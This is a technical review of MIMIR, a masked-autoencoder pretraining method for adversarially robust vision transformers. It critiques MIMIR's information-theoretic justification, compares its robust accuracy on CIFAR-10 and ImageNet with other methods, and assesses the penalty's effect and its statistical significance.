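The penalty lowers the left-hand side, while the reconstruction loss should keep $I(x;z)$ high. Vincent and colleagues showed in 2008, for denoising autoencoders, that reducing the reconstruction error raises a lower bound on $I(x;z)$. If the sum falls while $I(x;z)$ stays high, $I(\delta;z)$ must fall, so the features lose information only about the perturbation.

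Independence does not give this equality. The encoder receives only the sum $x+\delta$, so for a fixed mask, the chain rule of information gives

$$I(x+\delta;z) = I(x;z) + I(\delta;z\,|\,x).$$

The last term is what the features reveal about the perturbation to someone who already has the clean image. When $x$ and $\delta$ are independent, having the clean image can only make the perturbation easier to work out from the features, so this term is at least $I(\delta;z)$. The correct statement is therefore

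$$I(x+\delta;z) \ge I(x;z) + I(\delta;z).$$

An example with single numbers shows the difference. Let $x$, $\delta$ and some noise $n$ be independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1, and let the feature be $z = x+\delta+n$, which has a variance of 3. Then

$$I(x+\delta;z) = \tfrac12\log_2 3 \approx 0.79 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(x;z) = I(\delta;z) = \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

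The two parts add up to only 0.58 bits. The missing 0.21 bits arise because $x$ and $\delta$ become related once $z$ is known. For example, if $z$ is 3 and $x$ is small, $\delta$ is probably large.

Under independence, the conclusion survives this correction. Rearranging the inequality gives

$$I(\delta;z) \le I(x+\delta;z) - I(x;z),$$

so lowering the total while holding $I(x;z)$ fixed still lowers the limit on the information about the perturbation. In the example, the limit is 0.50 bits and the true value is 0.29.

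Whether an encoder can lower one part and keep the other depends on the data. It can't in the Gaussian example, because $x$ and $\delta$ have the same distribution and any feature computed from their sum contains as much information about one as about the other. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 cuts the information about the perturbation from 0.29 to 0.13 bits, and the information about the image falls by the same amount. Real images have structure that perturbations mostly lack, so an encoder has a better chance of separating the two.

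### Real attacks depend on the image

PGD and MIMIR's own pretraining attack both follow the gradient at a particular image, so $x$ and $\delta$ are not independent. Xu and colleagues call the independence assumption mild in some settings and give the example of universal perturbations, where one perturbation fools a model on many images. A single fixed perturbation is independent of the image, but it has zero entropy, so $I(\delta;z) = 0$ for every network, including one that the perturbation fools completely.

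The argument can fail completely when the perturbation depends on the image. In the Gaussian example, if the attacker always sets $\delta = x/2$, then $I(x+\delta;z)$, $I(x;z)$ and $I(\delta;z)$ are all 0.85 bits. The argument by subtraction would give $I(\delta;z) = 0$, although the features hold as much information about the perturbation as about the image.

The same problem arises for any attack without random choices. Anyone who has the clean image and the model can rerun the attack and get the perturbation. Features that allow a perfect reconstruction of the clean image therefore carry complete information about the perturbation too, however robust they are. Subtracting what the clean image already reveals doesn't help, since $I(\delta;z|x)$ is then zero for every network, even a fragile one. By the chain rule, $I(x+\delta;z) = I(x;z)$, so the penalty can only reduce information about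 the image. Robustness depends on whether the features change when the perturbation is added, which neither quantity measures.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, used a similar split for classifiers trained with labels. Their theorem keeps the terms that the simple sum omits. When $z$ depends only on the attacked image, it reduces to

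$$I(x+\delta;z) = I(x;z) + I(\delta;z) - I(x;\delta;z).$$

The three-way term $I(x;\delta;z)$ equals $I(\delta;z) - I(\delta;z|x)$, which is −0.21 bits in the independent Gaussian example. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial noise usually depends on the image, but they argue from diagrams of overlapping entropies that the term is small because a prediction is either right or wrong. For an attack without random choices, the term equals $I(\delta;z)$, so it is small only if the output carries little information about the attack, which is what the defence is supposed to achieve.

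Zhou and colleagues' defence raises an estimate of the information about the clean image and lowers a separate estimate for the perturbation, whereas MIMIR penalises the total. The estimates come from two small networks, which they train on images where the attack succeeds. One network learns to score the classifier's outputs high for clean images and low for attacked ones, and the other learns the reverse. The networks are therefore closer to detectors of successful attacks than to measures of mutual information.

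When Zhou and colleagues added these terms to standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 42.38% to 44.79%. Under AutoAttack, it rose only from 39.01% to 39.26%, less than the reported variation of about half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose more, from 11.27% to 12.29%. So even a method that treats the two kinds of information separately brought only small gains under the stronger attack.

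### A bottleneck for masked autoencoders without attacks

*Learning Mask Invariant Mutual Information for Masked Image Modeling* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, ICLR 2025) gives a different information-bottleneck account of masked autoencoders. Its method, MI-MAE, is designed to learn better features for ordinary images, and its training uses no adversarially attacked images. It shows the encoder each image four times, with a different quarter of the patches visible each time, so that the four views together cover the whole image.

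MI-MAE adds two terms to the reconstruction loss:

- One raises the information that the features of different views share. It rewards the encoder for giving two views of the same image similar features, compared with views of other images.
- The other is meant to lower the information between the features of a view and its visible patches, much like MIMIR's penalty.

For the term that lowers information, a small network $q$ learns to predict a view's features $z_j$ from its visible patches $X_j$. With $N$ views per image, the penalty for view $j$ is

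$$\log q(z_j|X_j) - \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log q(z_k|X_j).$$

The penalty is high when the patches predict their own view's features better than those of the other views. It comes from an upper bound on mutual information in which the average should run over unrelated samples, but Huang and colleagues write the formula with an average over views of the same image. The penalty is then zero if all four views have identical features, even if those features reveal everything about the image. In this form, it removes information specific to one view but doesn't compress information about the image as a whole. Both terms would therefore push the encoder towards features that do not depend on the mask.

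Huang and colleagues tested the terms separately by pretraining a ViT-B on ImageNet for 50 epochs. They compared it with a plain masked autoencoder trained for 200 epochs, so that both processed the same number of masked images.

| Pretraining loss | Natural accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 82.2% |
| Reconstruction, more shared information between views | 82.5% |
| Reconstruction, less information about visible patches | 82.4% |
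| Reconstruction and both information terms | 82.8% |

Without the reconstruction loss, training on shared information between views collapsed. This fits the case of the grey picture, where the information terms alone cannot ensure useful features. Huang and colleagues add both information terms only after the reconstruction loss has fallen below 0.5.

In longer runs, MI-MAE reached 84.1% after 400 epochs, compared with 83.6% for a masked autoencoder after 1,600. For the smaller ViT-S, the figures were 79.8% and 78.4%. Information terms can therefore improve masked pretraining even when there is no perturbation to remove. If accuracy rises after adding such a term, in MIMIR or elsewhere, that alone does not show that the features have lost information about an attack.

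Huang and colleagues also claim better robustness, arguing that a bottleneck suppresses noise. They tested this on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 35.9% to 37.4%, and corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 51.7 to 49.5. Neither test involves an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation, and Huang and colleagues report no results under PGD or AutoAttack. They fine-tuned on clean images, and the same kind of training left both of Xu and colleagues' ImageNet models below 0.2% accuracy under PGD. The gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C are therefore no reason to expect MI-MAE to resist an attack.

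## How much does accuracy under attack improve?

On CIFAR-10, a ViT-S that starts from MIMIR weights classifies twice as many attacked images correctly as one trained from scratch. On ImageNet, where the competing methods are stronger, plain vision transformers gain two to four percentage points and other networks gain almost nothing.

### Twice the accuracy on CIFAR-10

In the preprint, Xu and colleagues compare six methods of adversarial training on a ViT-S. They ran each method for 300 epochs from scratch, and for 100 epochs on an encoder pretrained with MIMIR for 800 epochs. The table gives natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

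| Adversarial training | Natural, from scratch | Natural, MIMIR | AutoAttack, from scratch | AutoAttack, MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.36% | 88.11% | 26.17% | 53.18% |
| TRADES | 74.96% | 88.19% | 24.90% | 51.70% |
| MART | 72.42% | 80.55% | 23.45% | 39.92% |
| Fast (one-step) | 76.81% | 87.22% | 21.41% | 35.89% |
| Generalist | 60.88% | 88.81% | 11.20% | 33.67% |
| DBAT | 68.32% | 88.56% | 5.25% | 24.59% |

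Robust accuracy rises by 14 to 27 points, and natural accuracy, measured on clean images, rises too. PGD training, the oldest method, is the most robust in both columns.

### A weak baseline

26.17% is a very low score for CIFAR-10. In the HBaR experiments, ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, reached 43.42% with the same PGD training. Xu and colleagues attribute their low figures to the difficulty of training vision transformers from scratch, and cite earlier work in which a ViT-B without pretraining stayed below 30%.

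Other researchers have trained vision transformers from scratch with much better results. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-B on only the real images in CIFAR-10 and measured 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Xu and colleagues' ViT-S, trained from scratch with the same TRADES loss and 2-pixel patches, reached 32.12% under PGD. The ViT-B is larger, but moving from ViT-S to ViT-B adds less than two points among MIMIR models, so the training recipe probably explains most of the difference. Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, averaged the weights over time, softened the labels and used a newer optimiser called Lion. The optimiser alone can make a large difference. In a longer run with generated images, the ViT-B reached 94.35% natural accuracy with Lion and 75.06% with SGD, the standard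 choice for convolutional networks.

MIMIR's own ViT-B scores 58.07% under 20-step PGD, only about a point above this better baseline, although its natural accuracy is 12 points higher (89.30% against 77.16%). It also takes much less time to train. By Xu and colleagues' timings, MIMIR's two stages take 23 hours on their four GPUs, while 1,000 epochs of ten-step adversarial training would take a ViT-B about 100 hours. But MIMIR used extra images, unlike the baseline.

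### Epochs, hours and generated images

Unequal computation cannot explain the gap between the two PGD models. MIMIR models trained for 900 epochs and the models trained from scratch for 300, a difference Xu and colleagues defend as standard practice for masked pretraining. But MIMIR's two stages took only about 8 hours, compared with 12 for 300 epochs of ten-step PGD training. The six MIMIR models also shared one encoder, so they needed 1,400 epochs in total, against 1,800 from scratch.

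The generated images are a more serious problem because Xu and colleagues do not say whether the models trained from scratch also had the 5 million that MIMIR used. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B with different shares of generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million, and their results indicate how much this could matter.

| Share of generated images | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
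|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images alone can add 17 points of robust accuracy. Even a small share of them raises natural accuracy from 77% to 89%, close to the gap between Xu and colleagues' PGD model trained from scratch (75%) and their MIMIR model (88%). The models trained from scratch might have had only real images, but the two groups' training recipes differ too much for this similarity to prove it.

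If the baselines were trained without the generated images, part of the 27-point gain comes from extra data. If they were trained with those images, 26.17% is an even poorer result, because a ResNet-18 with generated images can exceed 55%. Either way, the gain doesn't measure what MIMIR would add to a well-trained model. A plain masked autoencoder with the same fine-tuning already reaches 50.49%.

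### Two to four points on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues used no generated images and compared MIMIR with the best published models instead of their own baselines. The closest match is *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). Both groups trained the same ViT-S and ViT-B for 300 epochs against a two-step automatic PGD attack. The main difference is the starting weights, which Singh and colleagues took from a model pretrained on clean images. At a budget of 4/255, the ViT-S reached 46.10% accuracy under AutoAttack with MIMIR, compared with 44.04% for Singh and colleagues, and the ViT-B reached 54.28%, compared with 50.30%. Natural accuracy was about two points higher with MIMIR for both models.

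A second pair of models supports this result. Liu and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), trained for 300 epochs against three-step PGD and reached 43.7% with a ViT-S and 49.7% with a ViT-B. MIMIR models trained with the same number of epochs and attack steps reached 45.90% and 53.84%. The gain is about two percentage points for the small model and four for the larger one under both fine-tuning attacks.

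Comparisons of pretraining methods need matched fine-tuning, because fine-tuning affects the result more than MIMIR does. A MIMIR-pretrained ViT-S scores 37.22% after 100 epochs of fine-tuning with one-step PGD, and 46.10% after 300 epochs with two-step automatic PGD. The older results in Xu and colleagues' comparison, such as 36.56% for a small transformer fine-tuned for 100 epochs with one-step PGD, are therefore weak evidence of how much pretraining helps.

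The two methods are less closely matched in total computation. MIMIR needs its own long pretraining, while a user of Singh and colleagues' recipe can download weights already trained on clean images. However, a MIMIR ViT-B reached 51.92% robust accuracy after only 100 epochs of fine-tuning with the same two-step attack, above Singh and colleagues' 50.30% after 300. For the ViT-B, at least, shorter fine-tuning offsets some of the pretraining time.

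### Almost no gain on other networks

MIMIR's advantage nearly disappears when the network is not a plain vision transformer. The table compares MIMIR with the strongest earlier model of each type. The last column gives the difference as a number of test images. AutoAttack ran on 5,000 images, so each counts for 0.02 percentage points. A convolutional stem is a small stack of convolutions that replaces the first step of a vision transformer, the linear map that turns each patch into a vector.

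| Network | Fine-tuning epochs (earlier / MIMIR) | Earlier model | MIMIR | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 300 / 300 | 44.04% | 46.10% | +103 |
| ViT-B | 300 / 300 | 50.30% | 54.28% | +199 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 300 / 300 | 48.08% | 48.44% | +18 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 250 / 300 | 54.66% | 54.04% | −31 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 / 300 | 48.60% | 48.76% | +8 |
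| Swin-B | 300 / 150 | 56.16% | 55.90% | −13 |
| Swin-L | 300 / 100 | 59.56% | 59.68% | +6 |

Much of the difference comes from the stem, which added 4.0 points to the ViT-S and 4.4 to the ViT-B in Singh and colleagues' models, more than MIMIR added to either. If the two improvements were independent, a ViT-S with both would reach about 50%, but it reached 48.44%. When Xu and colleagues pretrained the stem itself with MIMIR, their ViT-S matched Singh and colleagues' ViT-S, and their ViT-B scored 0.42 points higher than the corresponding ViT-B.

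MIMIR and the stem may solve the same problem. Reconstructing hidden patches during pre-training teaches a plain vision transformer how neighbouring pixels relate, while convolutions and Swin's local windows build such relations into the network. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the table better than the idea that MIMIR works by removing information about attacks, because that should help every type of network.

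The Swin results have a more favourable side. MIMIR matched the earlier models with a half or a third of their fine-tuning epochs.

### What a difference of six images means

A test on 5,000 images only estimates a model's accuracy on all the images it might meet. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ images, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5000}} \approx 0.0071,$$

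or 0.7 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%. A 95% interval is about twice that in each direction, so MIMIR's 59.68% for Swin-L is compatible with anything from 58.3% to 61.0%.

For two models tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point. The ViT-S gain of 2.06 points would then be only just convincing and the ViT-B gain of 3.98 clearly so. But these models share the same test images, which makes the comparison more precise. An image that both models get right, or both get wrong, does not affect the difference. Only the images on which they disagree count. If one model alone is right on $b$ images and the other alone on $c$, the standard error of the difference is approximately

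$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If two ViT-S models disagree on 1,000 of the 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.63 points, less than a third of a 2.06-point gain. If they disagree on 500, the standard error is 0.45 points. The gains for plain vision transformers are therefore very unlikely to be due to the choice of test images.

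The last five rows of the table are best read as ties, even after accounting for the models being tested on the same images. If the two Swin-L models disagreed on only 100 images, MIMIR's lead of six would mean a split of 53 to 47, which coin tosses could easily produce. The deficit of 31 images for the ViT-B with a convolutional stem would reach two standard errors only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 240. Readers cannot do this calculation exactly because Xu and colleagues publish total scores, not the images on which the models disagree.

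Random variation in training adds to this uncertainty. Xu and colleagues trained a ViT-S three times on ImageNet with one-step fine-tuning, and its accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Two runs of the same recipe would then typically differ by about 0.1 points, almost as much as the Swin-L lead. The small deviation does not mean the sampling error is small, because every run was tested on the same images.

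### First place on RobustBench

MIMIR nevertheless ranks first in the well-known *RobustBench* because of those six images. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone finds one. It generally excludes defences that use randomness or have zero gradients. In release 1.1.1, which the software index Ecosyste.ms dates to April 2025, the MIMIR Swin-L is first in the ImageNet table for budgets of 4/255 and the MIMIR Swin-B is tenth. Liu and colleagues' models are second and eighth. The plain MIMIR ViT-B is not in the table, but its 54.28% would put it thirteenth.

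The table covers only models that anyone can download through the benchmark, and Croce and colleagues note that the full leaderboard has a few more. It leaves out an important model, AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their largest version, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet with the same budget and a test of the same size, more than 11 points above the MIMIR Swin-L. It has roughly five times as many parameters as a Swin-L and trained on over a billion captioned images from the web, about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet has. Because the two models differ in data, size and computation, the gap is not evidence against MIMIR as a method of pretraining. But Xu and colleagues' claim to outperform the state of the art on ImageNet holds at most among models of similar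 size and training data, and even there the Swin-B does not outperform the best model.

Xu and colleagues include AdvXL in their comparison of ViT-B models, with 53.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. MIMIR reaches 54.28% under AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test, so its real advantage over AdvXL is probably larger than the 1.3-point gap between these figures.

AdvXL also offers a form of adversarial pretraining that uses labels and needs less computation. In the ViT-B experiments that used only ImageNet, Wang and colleagues first trained for 200 epochs on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with a one-step attack, and then for 20 epochs on full-size images with a three-step attack. The model reached 73.0% natural accuracy and 52.5% under 20-step PGD. When they hid 75% of the patches instead of shrinking the images, which takes the same computation, accuracy under attack was only 46.5%.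 Masking is thus a poor way to save time when the task is classification, although it works well for reconstruction. MIMIR's best ViT-B, pretrained for 800 epochs and fine-tuned for 300, is more robust than either version.

### Far behind on CIFAR-10

The best model in Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, a very large convolutional network, has 73.71% accuracy under attack. MIMIR is not in the table, but its ViT-S would rank 64th with 53.18%. Its best model on this dataset, a ConViT-B, would rank 57th with 55.64%. ConViT-B is a transformer with a built-in bias toward nearby patches. A ResNet-18 variant trained with generated images scores higher than both MIMIR models, at 58.50%.

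Plain vision transformers can reach much higher accuracy under attack without any pretraining. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B, trained with TRADES for 2,000 epochs using the pool of 50 million generated images, reached 71.31% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points above the MIMIR ViT-B with the same patch size. Tripling the epochs raised this to 72.52%. A larger ViT-L trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97%, with 95.76% natural accuracy, which is higher than any entry in the April 2025 table.

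The two ViT-B models are of similar size, but Wu and colleagues had ten times as many generated images and trained on attacked, labelled images for 20 times as many epochs. When Xu and colleagues extended MIMIR's fine-tuning from 100 to 800 epochs and added stronger data augmentation, the ViT-B's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 58.07% to 62.75%. Neither group tested whether MIMIR weights would still help with the longer recipe and the larger pool of images. With so much data and training, a better starting point might make little difference to the final accuracy, though it could still reduce the training needed to reach it.

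## How much of the improvement comes from the information term?

The information penalty adds about 1.3 percentage points of robust accuracy in each of the two experiments that test it separately, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. MIMIR's other three components are masked pretraining, the use of attacked images as inputs, and adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning matters most, because the model has no robustness without it.

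### What fine-tuning contributes

The earlier CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results showed that a MIMIR model fine-tuned only on clean images keeps less than 1% accuracy under PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Xu and colleagues measured 0.00% after both 5 and 50 epochs, and a plain masked autoencoder did no better.

MIMIR did have higher natural accuracy than the plain masked autoencoder in eight of nine comparisons across three networks and three datasets, by up to 2.1 points, and tied in the ninth. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the harder reconstruction task. If they are right, part of MIMIR's advantage after adversarial fine-tuning may come from generally better features, whether or not those features have lost information about attacks.

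Xu and colleagues also argue that pretraining accounts for most of the final performance, because 5 or 10 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning bring a MIMIR ViT-S close to its accuracy after 100. But they did not repeat this test with a plain masked autoencoder, which might adapt just as fast. Some of their other results suggest fine-tuning has a large effect. On CIFAR-10, a MIMIR ViT-T scored 50.30% under PGD after 50 epochs and 57.51% after 100, although other settings may have changed too.

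Better fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of a MIMIR ViT-S on ImageNet by 8.9 points under AutoAttack. Going from one attack step to two added 0.9 points, replacing PGD with Auto-PGD added 4.7, and training for 300 epochs instead of 100 added 3.2. According to Xu's dissertation, the longer runs also used stronger data augmentation.

### Attacked inputs and the penalty on CIFAR-10

The clearest test of the penalty uses a ViT-T on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues pretrained it for 800 epochs in several ways, then fine-tuned each version for 50 epochs against ten-step PGD. An adversarial MAE is MIMIR with the penalty's weight $\lambda$ set to zero.

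| Pretraining | Measure in the penalty | $\lambda$ | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masked autoencoder | None | 0 | 69.02% | 42.31% |
| Adversarial MAE | None | 0 | 74.69% | 46.28% |
| MIMIR | HSIC | 0.000001 | 74.90% | 46.19% |
| MIMIR | HSIC | 0.00001 | 76.30% | 47.60% |
| MIMIR | HSIC | 0.001 | 69.63% | 43.17% |
| MIMIR | Matrix-based | 0.000001 | 74.60% | 45.66% |
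| MIMIR | Matrix-based | 0.00001 | 75.53% | 46.75% |
| MIMIR | Matrix-based | 0.001 | 75.00% | 46.11% |

The best MIMIR model is 5.3 points more robust than the plain masked autoencoder. Attacking the inputs accounts for 4.0 of those points and the penalty for 1.3, or about a quarter. The gain in natural accuracy splits similarly, with 5.7 points from the attacked inputs and 1.6 from the penalty.

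Xu acknowledges in the dissertation that the method outperforms related work even without the penalty, and treats the further improvement from the penalty as confirmation of the theory. That conclusion is too strong, because many kinds of extra loss terms can improve a model slightly, and the theory does not predict how the result depends on $\lambda$.

With HSIC, only one of the three weights tested, 0.00001, beats having no penalty. At a tenth of that weight the gain disappears, and at a hundred times that weight the model loses most of the improvement from the attacked inputs. The HBaR experiments showed a similar pattern, in which robustness was highest at a moderate HSIC value and collapsed below it. Xu and colleagues tested no weights between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the best weight could lie in that range.

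A large weight also affects robustness differently under the two measures. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the HSIC model is 2.9 points less robust than the matrix-based one, although the matrix-based measure can reach much higher values. Both measures are meant to be proxies for the same mutual information. Because their scales differ, equal weights may not constrain the features equally, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the improvement comes from reducing mutual information.

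### Could 1.3 points be chance?

The gain on CIFAR-10 is 132 of the 10,000 test images. If the two models disagreed on 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the gain.

Random variation in training is harder to rule out, because Xu and colleagues give no spread for any row of the table. For a larger model, a ViT-S, they report a mean accuracy under PGD of 56.68% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points. An earlier set of three runs in Xu's dissertation, with half as many epochs in each stage, gave 47.24% and a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Compared with either standard deviation, an effect of 1.3 points would look very large. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, an observed value of 0.12 is compatible with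 a true value as high as 0.75.

The table gives a rough estimate of the variation between runs. At $\lambda = 0.000001$ the penalty is so weak that both models are nearly repeats of the adversarial MAE. The three models score 46.28%, 46.19% and 45.66%, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points. If that is the normal variation between runs, it is unlikely to explain MIMIR's 47.60%.

However, it is also the highest of six scores, and Xu and colleagues chose their settings from the same table. Among six equally good models with that much variation, the best would on average score 0.4 points above the mean by luck alone. Chance could therefore account for about a third of the gain. The effect is most likely real but smaller than the measured gain.

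The fine-tuning learning rate affects the result more than the penalty does. All the models in the table used the masked autoencoder's default of 0.0005, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is too low for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Doubling it raised the best MIMIR model to 49.56%, a gain of 2.0 points, and a rate of 0.1 gave 50.40%, a gain of 2.8. The paper reports results at these higher rates only for MIMIR, so the penalty's advantage could shrink, vanish or grow if the adversarial MAE were fine-tuned at the same rates.

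### ImageNet and a collapsed baseline

On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues added the components one at a time to a ViT-S. They adversarially fine-tuned every model in the table for 100 epochs with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Pretraining | Attack steps in fine-tuning | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 66.02% | 31.40% |
| Ordinary training on clean, labelled images | 1 | 67.04% | 33.70% |
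| Plain masked autoencoder | 1 | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| Adversarial MAE | 1 | 68.24% | 19.32% |
| MIMIR | 1 | 71.02% | 37.22% |
| Adversarial MAE | 2 | 69.96% | 36.90% |
| MIMIR | 2 | 70.78% | 38.16% |

With one-step fine-tuning, MIMIR is 5.8 points more robust than a model without pretraining. Pretraining a plain masked autoencoder, with no attack or penalty, provides 4.2 of those points.

Some of that benefit may disappear with longer training. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu and colleagues tried several kinds of pretraining before adversarial training and concluded that its main advantage is faster convergence. After 100 epochs, a Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger set of labelled photographs, was about as robust as one trained from scratch. When a ViT-B started from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, its performance dropped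 severely during adversarial training.

The 18-point gap between MIMIR's 37.22% and the adversarial MAE's 19.32% is a misleading measure of the penalty's effect. Xu and colleagues attribute the latter's low score to catastrophic overfitting, which leaves a model unable to resist anything stronger than a one-step attack. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes catastrophic overfitting as a core problem of one-step adversarial training from scratch.

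The problem arises because a one-step attack moves most pixel values straight to the edge of the budget. With a budget of 4/255, a red value of 120 usually ends at 116 or 124. The classifier can learn to be correct at those values but still be wrong at 122, which the training attack rarely produces. It then has very high accuracy on the training attack, but an attack with several smaller steps finds images it misclassifies. A second step makes this shortcut harder to learn because the attack recomputes the gradient partway.

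With two-step fine-tuning, the adversarial MAE recovered and reached 36.90%, compared with 38.16% for MIMIR. The fair estimate of the penalty's effect on ImageNet is therefore 1.3 points, or 63 of the 5,000 test images. That exceeds two standard errors only if the two models' results differ on fewer than about 1,000 images. The penalty may also have kept MIMIR from collapsing, but the plain masked autoencoder did not collapse either, even without a penalty, and one failed run is too little evidence to tell.

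Attacked inputs seem to matter much less here than on CIFAR-10. If a plain masked autoencoder gained as much from the second attack step as MIMIR did (0.9 points), it would reach about 36.6%, 0.3 points below the adversarial MAE. The penalty would then account for four fifths of MIMIR's lead over plain masked pretraining, compared with a quarter on CIFAR-10. This is the most favourable evidence for the information term, but the 36.6% is an estimate, because no one has reported training that model.

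Xu and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ on ImageNet that they had chosen on CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet batches were four times as large. HSIC can depend on the batch size $N$. For completely dissimilar images and features it is about $1/N$, so the penalty would be a quarter as strong on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, weakening the penalty tenfold was enough to remove the gain.

### Six networks against plain masked pretraining

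Xu and colleagues also compared MIMIR with a plain masked autoencoder on six networks, pretrained for 800 epochs and adversarially fine-tuned for 100 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Plain masked autoencoder | MIMIR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 44.27% | 52.96% | 8.7 |
| ViT-S | 50.49% | 53.18% | 2.7 |
| ViT-B | 52.42% | 54.55% | 2.1 |
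| ConViT-T | 41.12% | 45.04% | 3.9 |
| ConViT-S | 51.13% | 52.54% | 1.4 |
| ConViT-B | 54.25% | 55.64% | 1.4 |

MIMIR does better in all six comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single result. The gains are largest for the smallest networks. The ViT-T result is an outlier. Under 20-step PGD, the MIMIR ViT-T has an accuracy of 57.51%, compared with 56.63% for the MIMIR ViT-S, which has about four times as many weights. Without the ViT-T result, the average gain falls from 3.4 points to 2.3.

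The comparison does not include an adversarial MAE, so these gains combine the effects of attacked inputs and the penalty. If the penalty accounted for a quarter of the gain, as in the CIFAR-10 ablation, it would add 0.3 to 0.7 points on the four larger networks. That ablation used a ViT-T, the network on which MIMIR has its most unusual result, so the penalty's share could be quite different on other networks.

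### An experiment that would isolate the penalty

A decisive test would train MIMIR and the adversarial MAE the same way except for $\lambda$. It would use several random seeds for both stages, fine-tune against an attack with more than one step, and choose $\lambda$ and each method's learning rate on images outside the test set. The final comparison would use AutoAttack and record the outcome for every image. By Xu and colleagues' timings, five runs of each method with a ViT-S on CIFAR-10 would take about 80 hours on four GPUs, plus tuning time. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.34 points, five runs of each method would easily detect a gain of 1.3 points, but detecting a gain of 0.35 points would take about 15 runs of each.

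Even a clear gain would not show why the penalty works. One control is to compute HSIC between the features and a shuffled batch of images, with $\lambda$ adjusted so that the gradients are about as large as before. This would still push features closer together but remove the link between each image and its own features. If the shuffled penalty helped as much as the real one, weaker dependence on the attacked image could not be the reason for the gain.

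Another control would replace the attacked images in the penalty with clean ones. On CIFAR-10, pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so unrelated perturbations of 8/255 would change the average squared distance between two images by only about 2%. The kernel similarities and the penalty would therefore barely change. If the two versions produced equally robust classifiers, the gain would not depend on measuring information about the attack.

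## Do the gains survive stronger and adaptive attacks?

MIMIR's lead over plain masked pretraining is about as large under AutoAttack as under ordinary PGD, so the lead probably isn't due to a weak attack. Xu and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks, but both reduce accuracy less than AutoAttack does, so they add little evidence. Others can run tougher tests because the trained models are public.

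### An ordinary network at test time

MIMIR's finished classifier is a vision transformer with a classification layer, without the decoder and information penalty used in training. It adds no noise to its features, so an attacker can compute exact gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels. The bottleneck defences that collapsed under stronger attacks were mostly trained without adversarial images, whereas MIMIR relies on adversarial fine-tuning.

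A model like this meets the entry conditions of *RobustBench*, which exclude models that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop before producing an output. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They argue that a standard set of attacks usually estimates robustness accurately for models that follow the rules. They still welcome adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's software displays a warning that a score may be too high.

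The track record of adversarial training also favours MIMIR. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage under adaptive attacks.

### The lead under PGD and AutoAttack

If MIMIR's advantage came from misleading gradients, a stronger attack should reduce the accuracy of MIMIR models more than that of plain masked autoencoders. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for six networks provide a check. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses when AutoAttack replaces 100-step PGD, and MIMIR's lead under each attack.

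| Network | Loss, plain masked autoencoder | Loss, MIMIR | MIMIR's lead under PGD | MIMIR's lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 4.16 | 4.42 | 8.95 | 8.69 |
| ViT-S | 3.45 | 3.16 | 2.40 | 2.69 |
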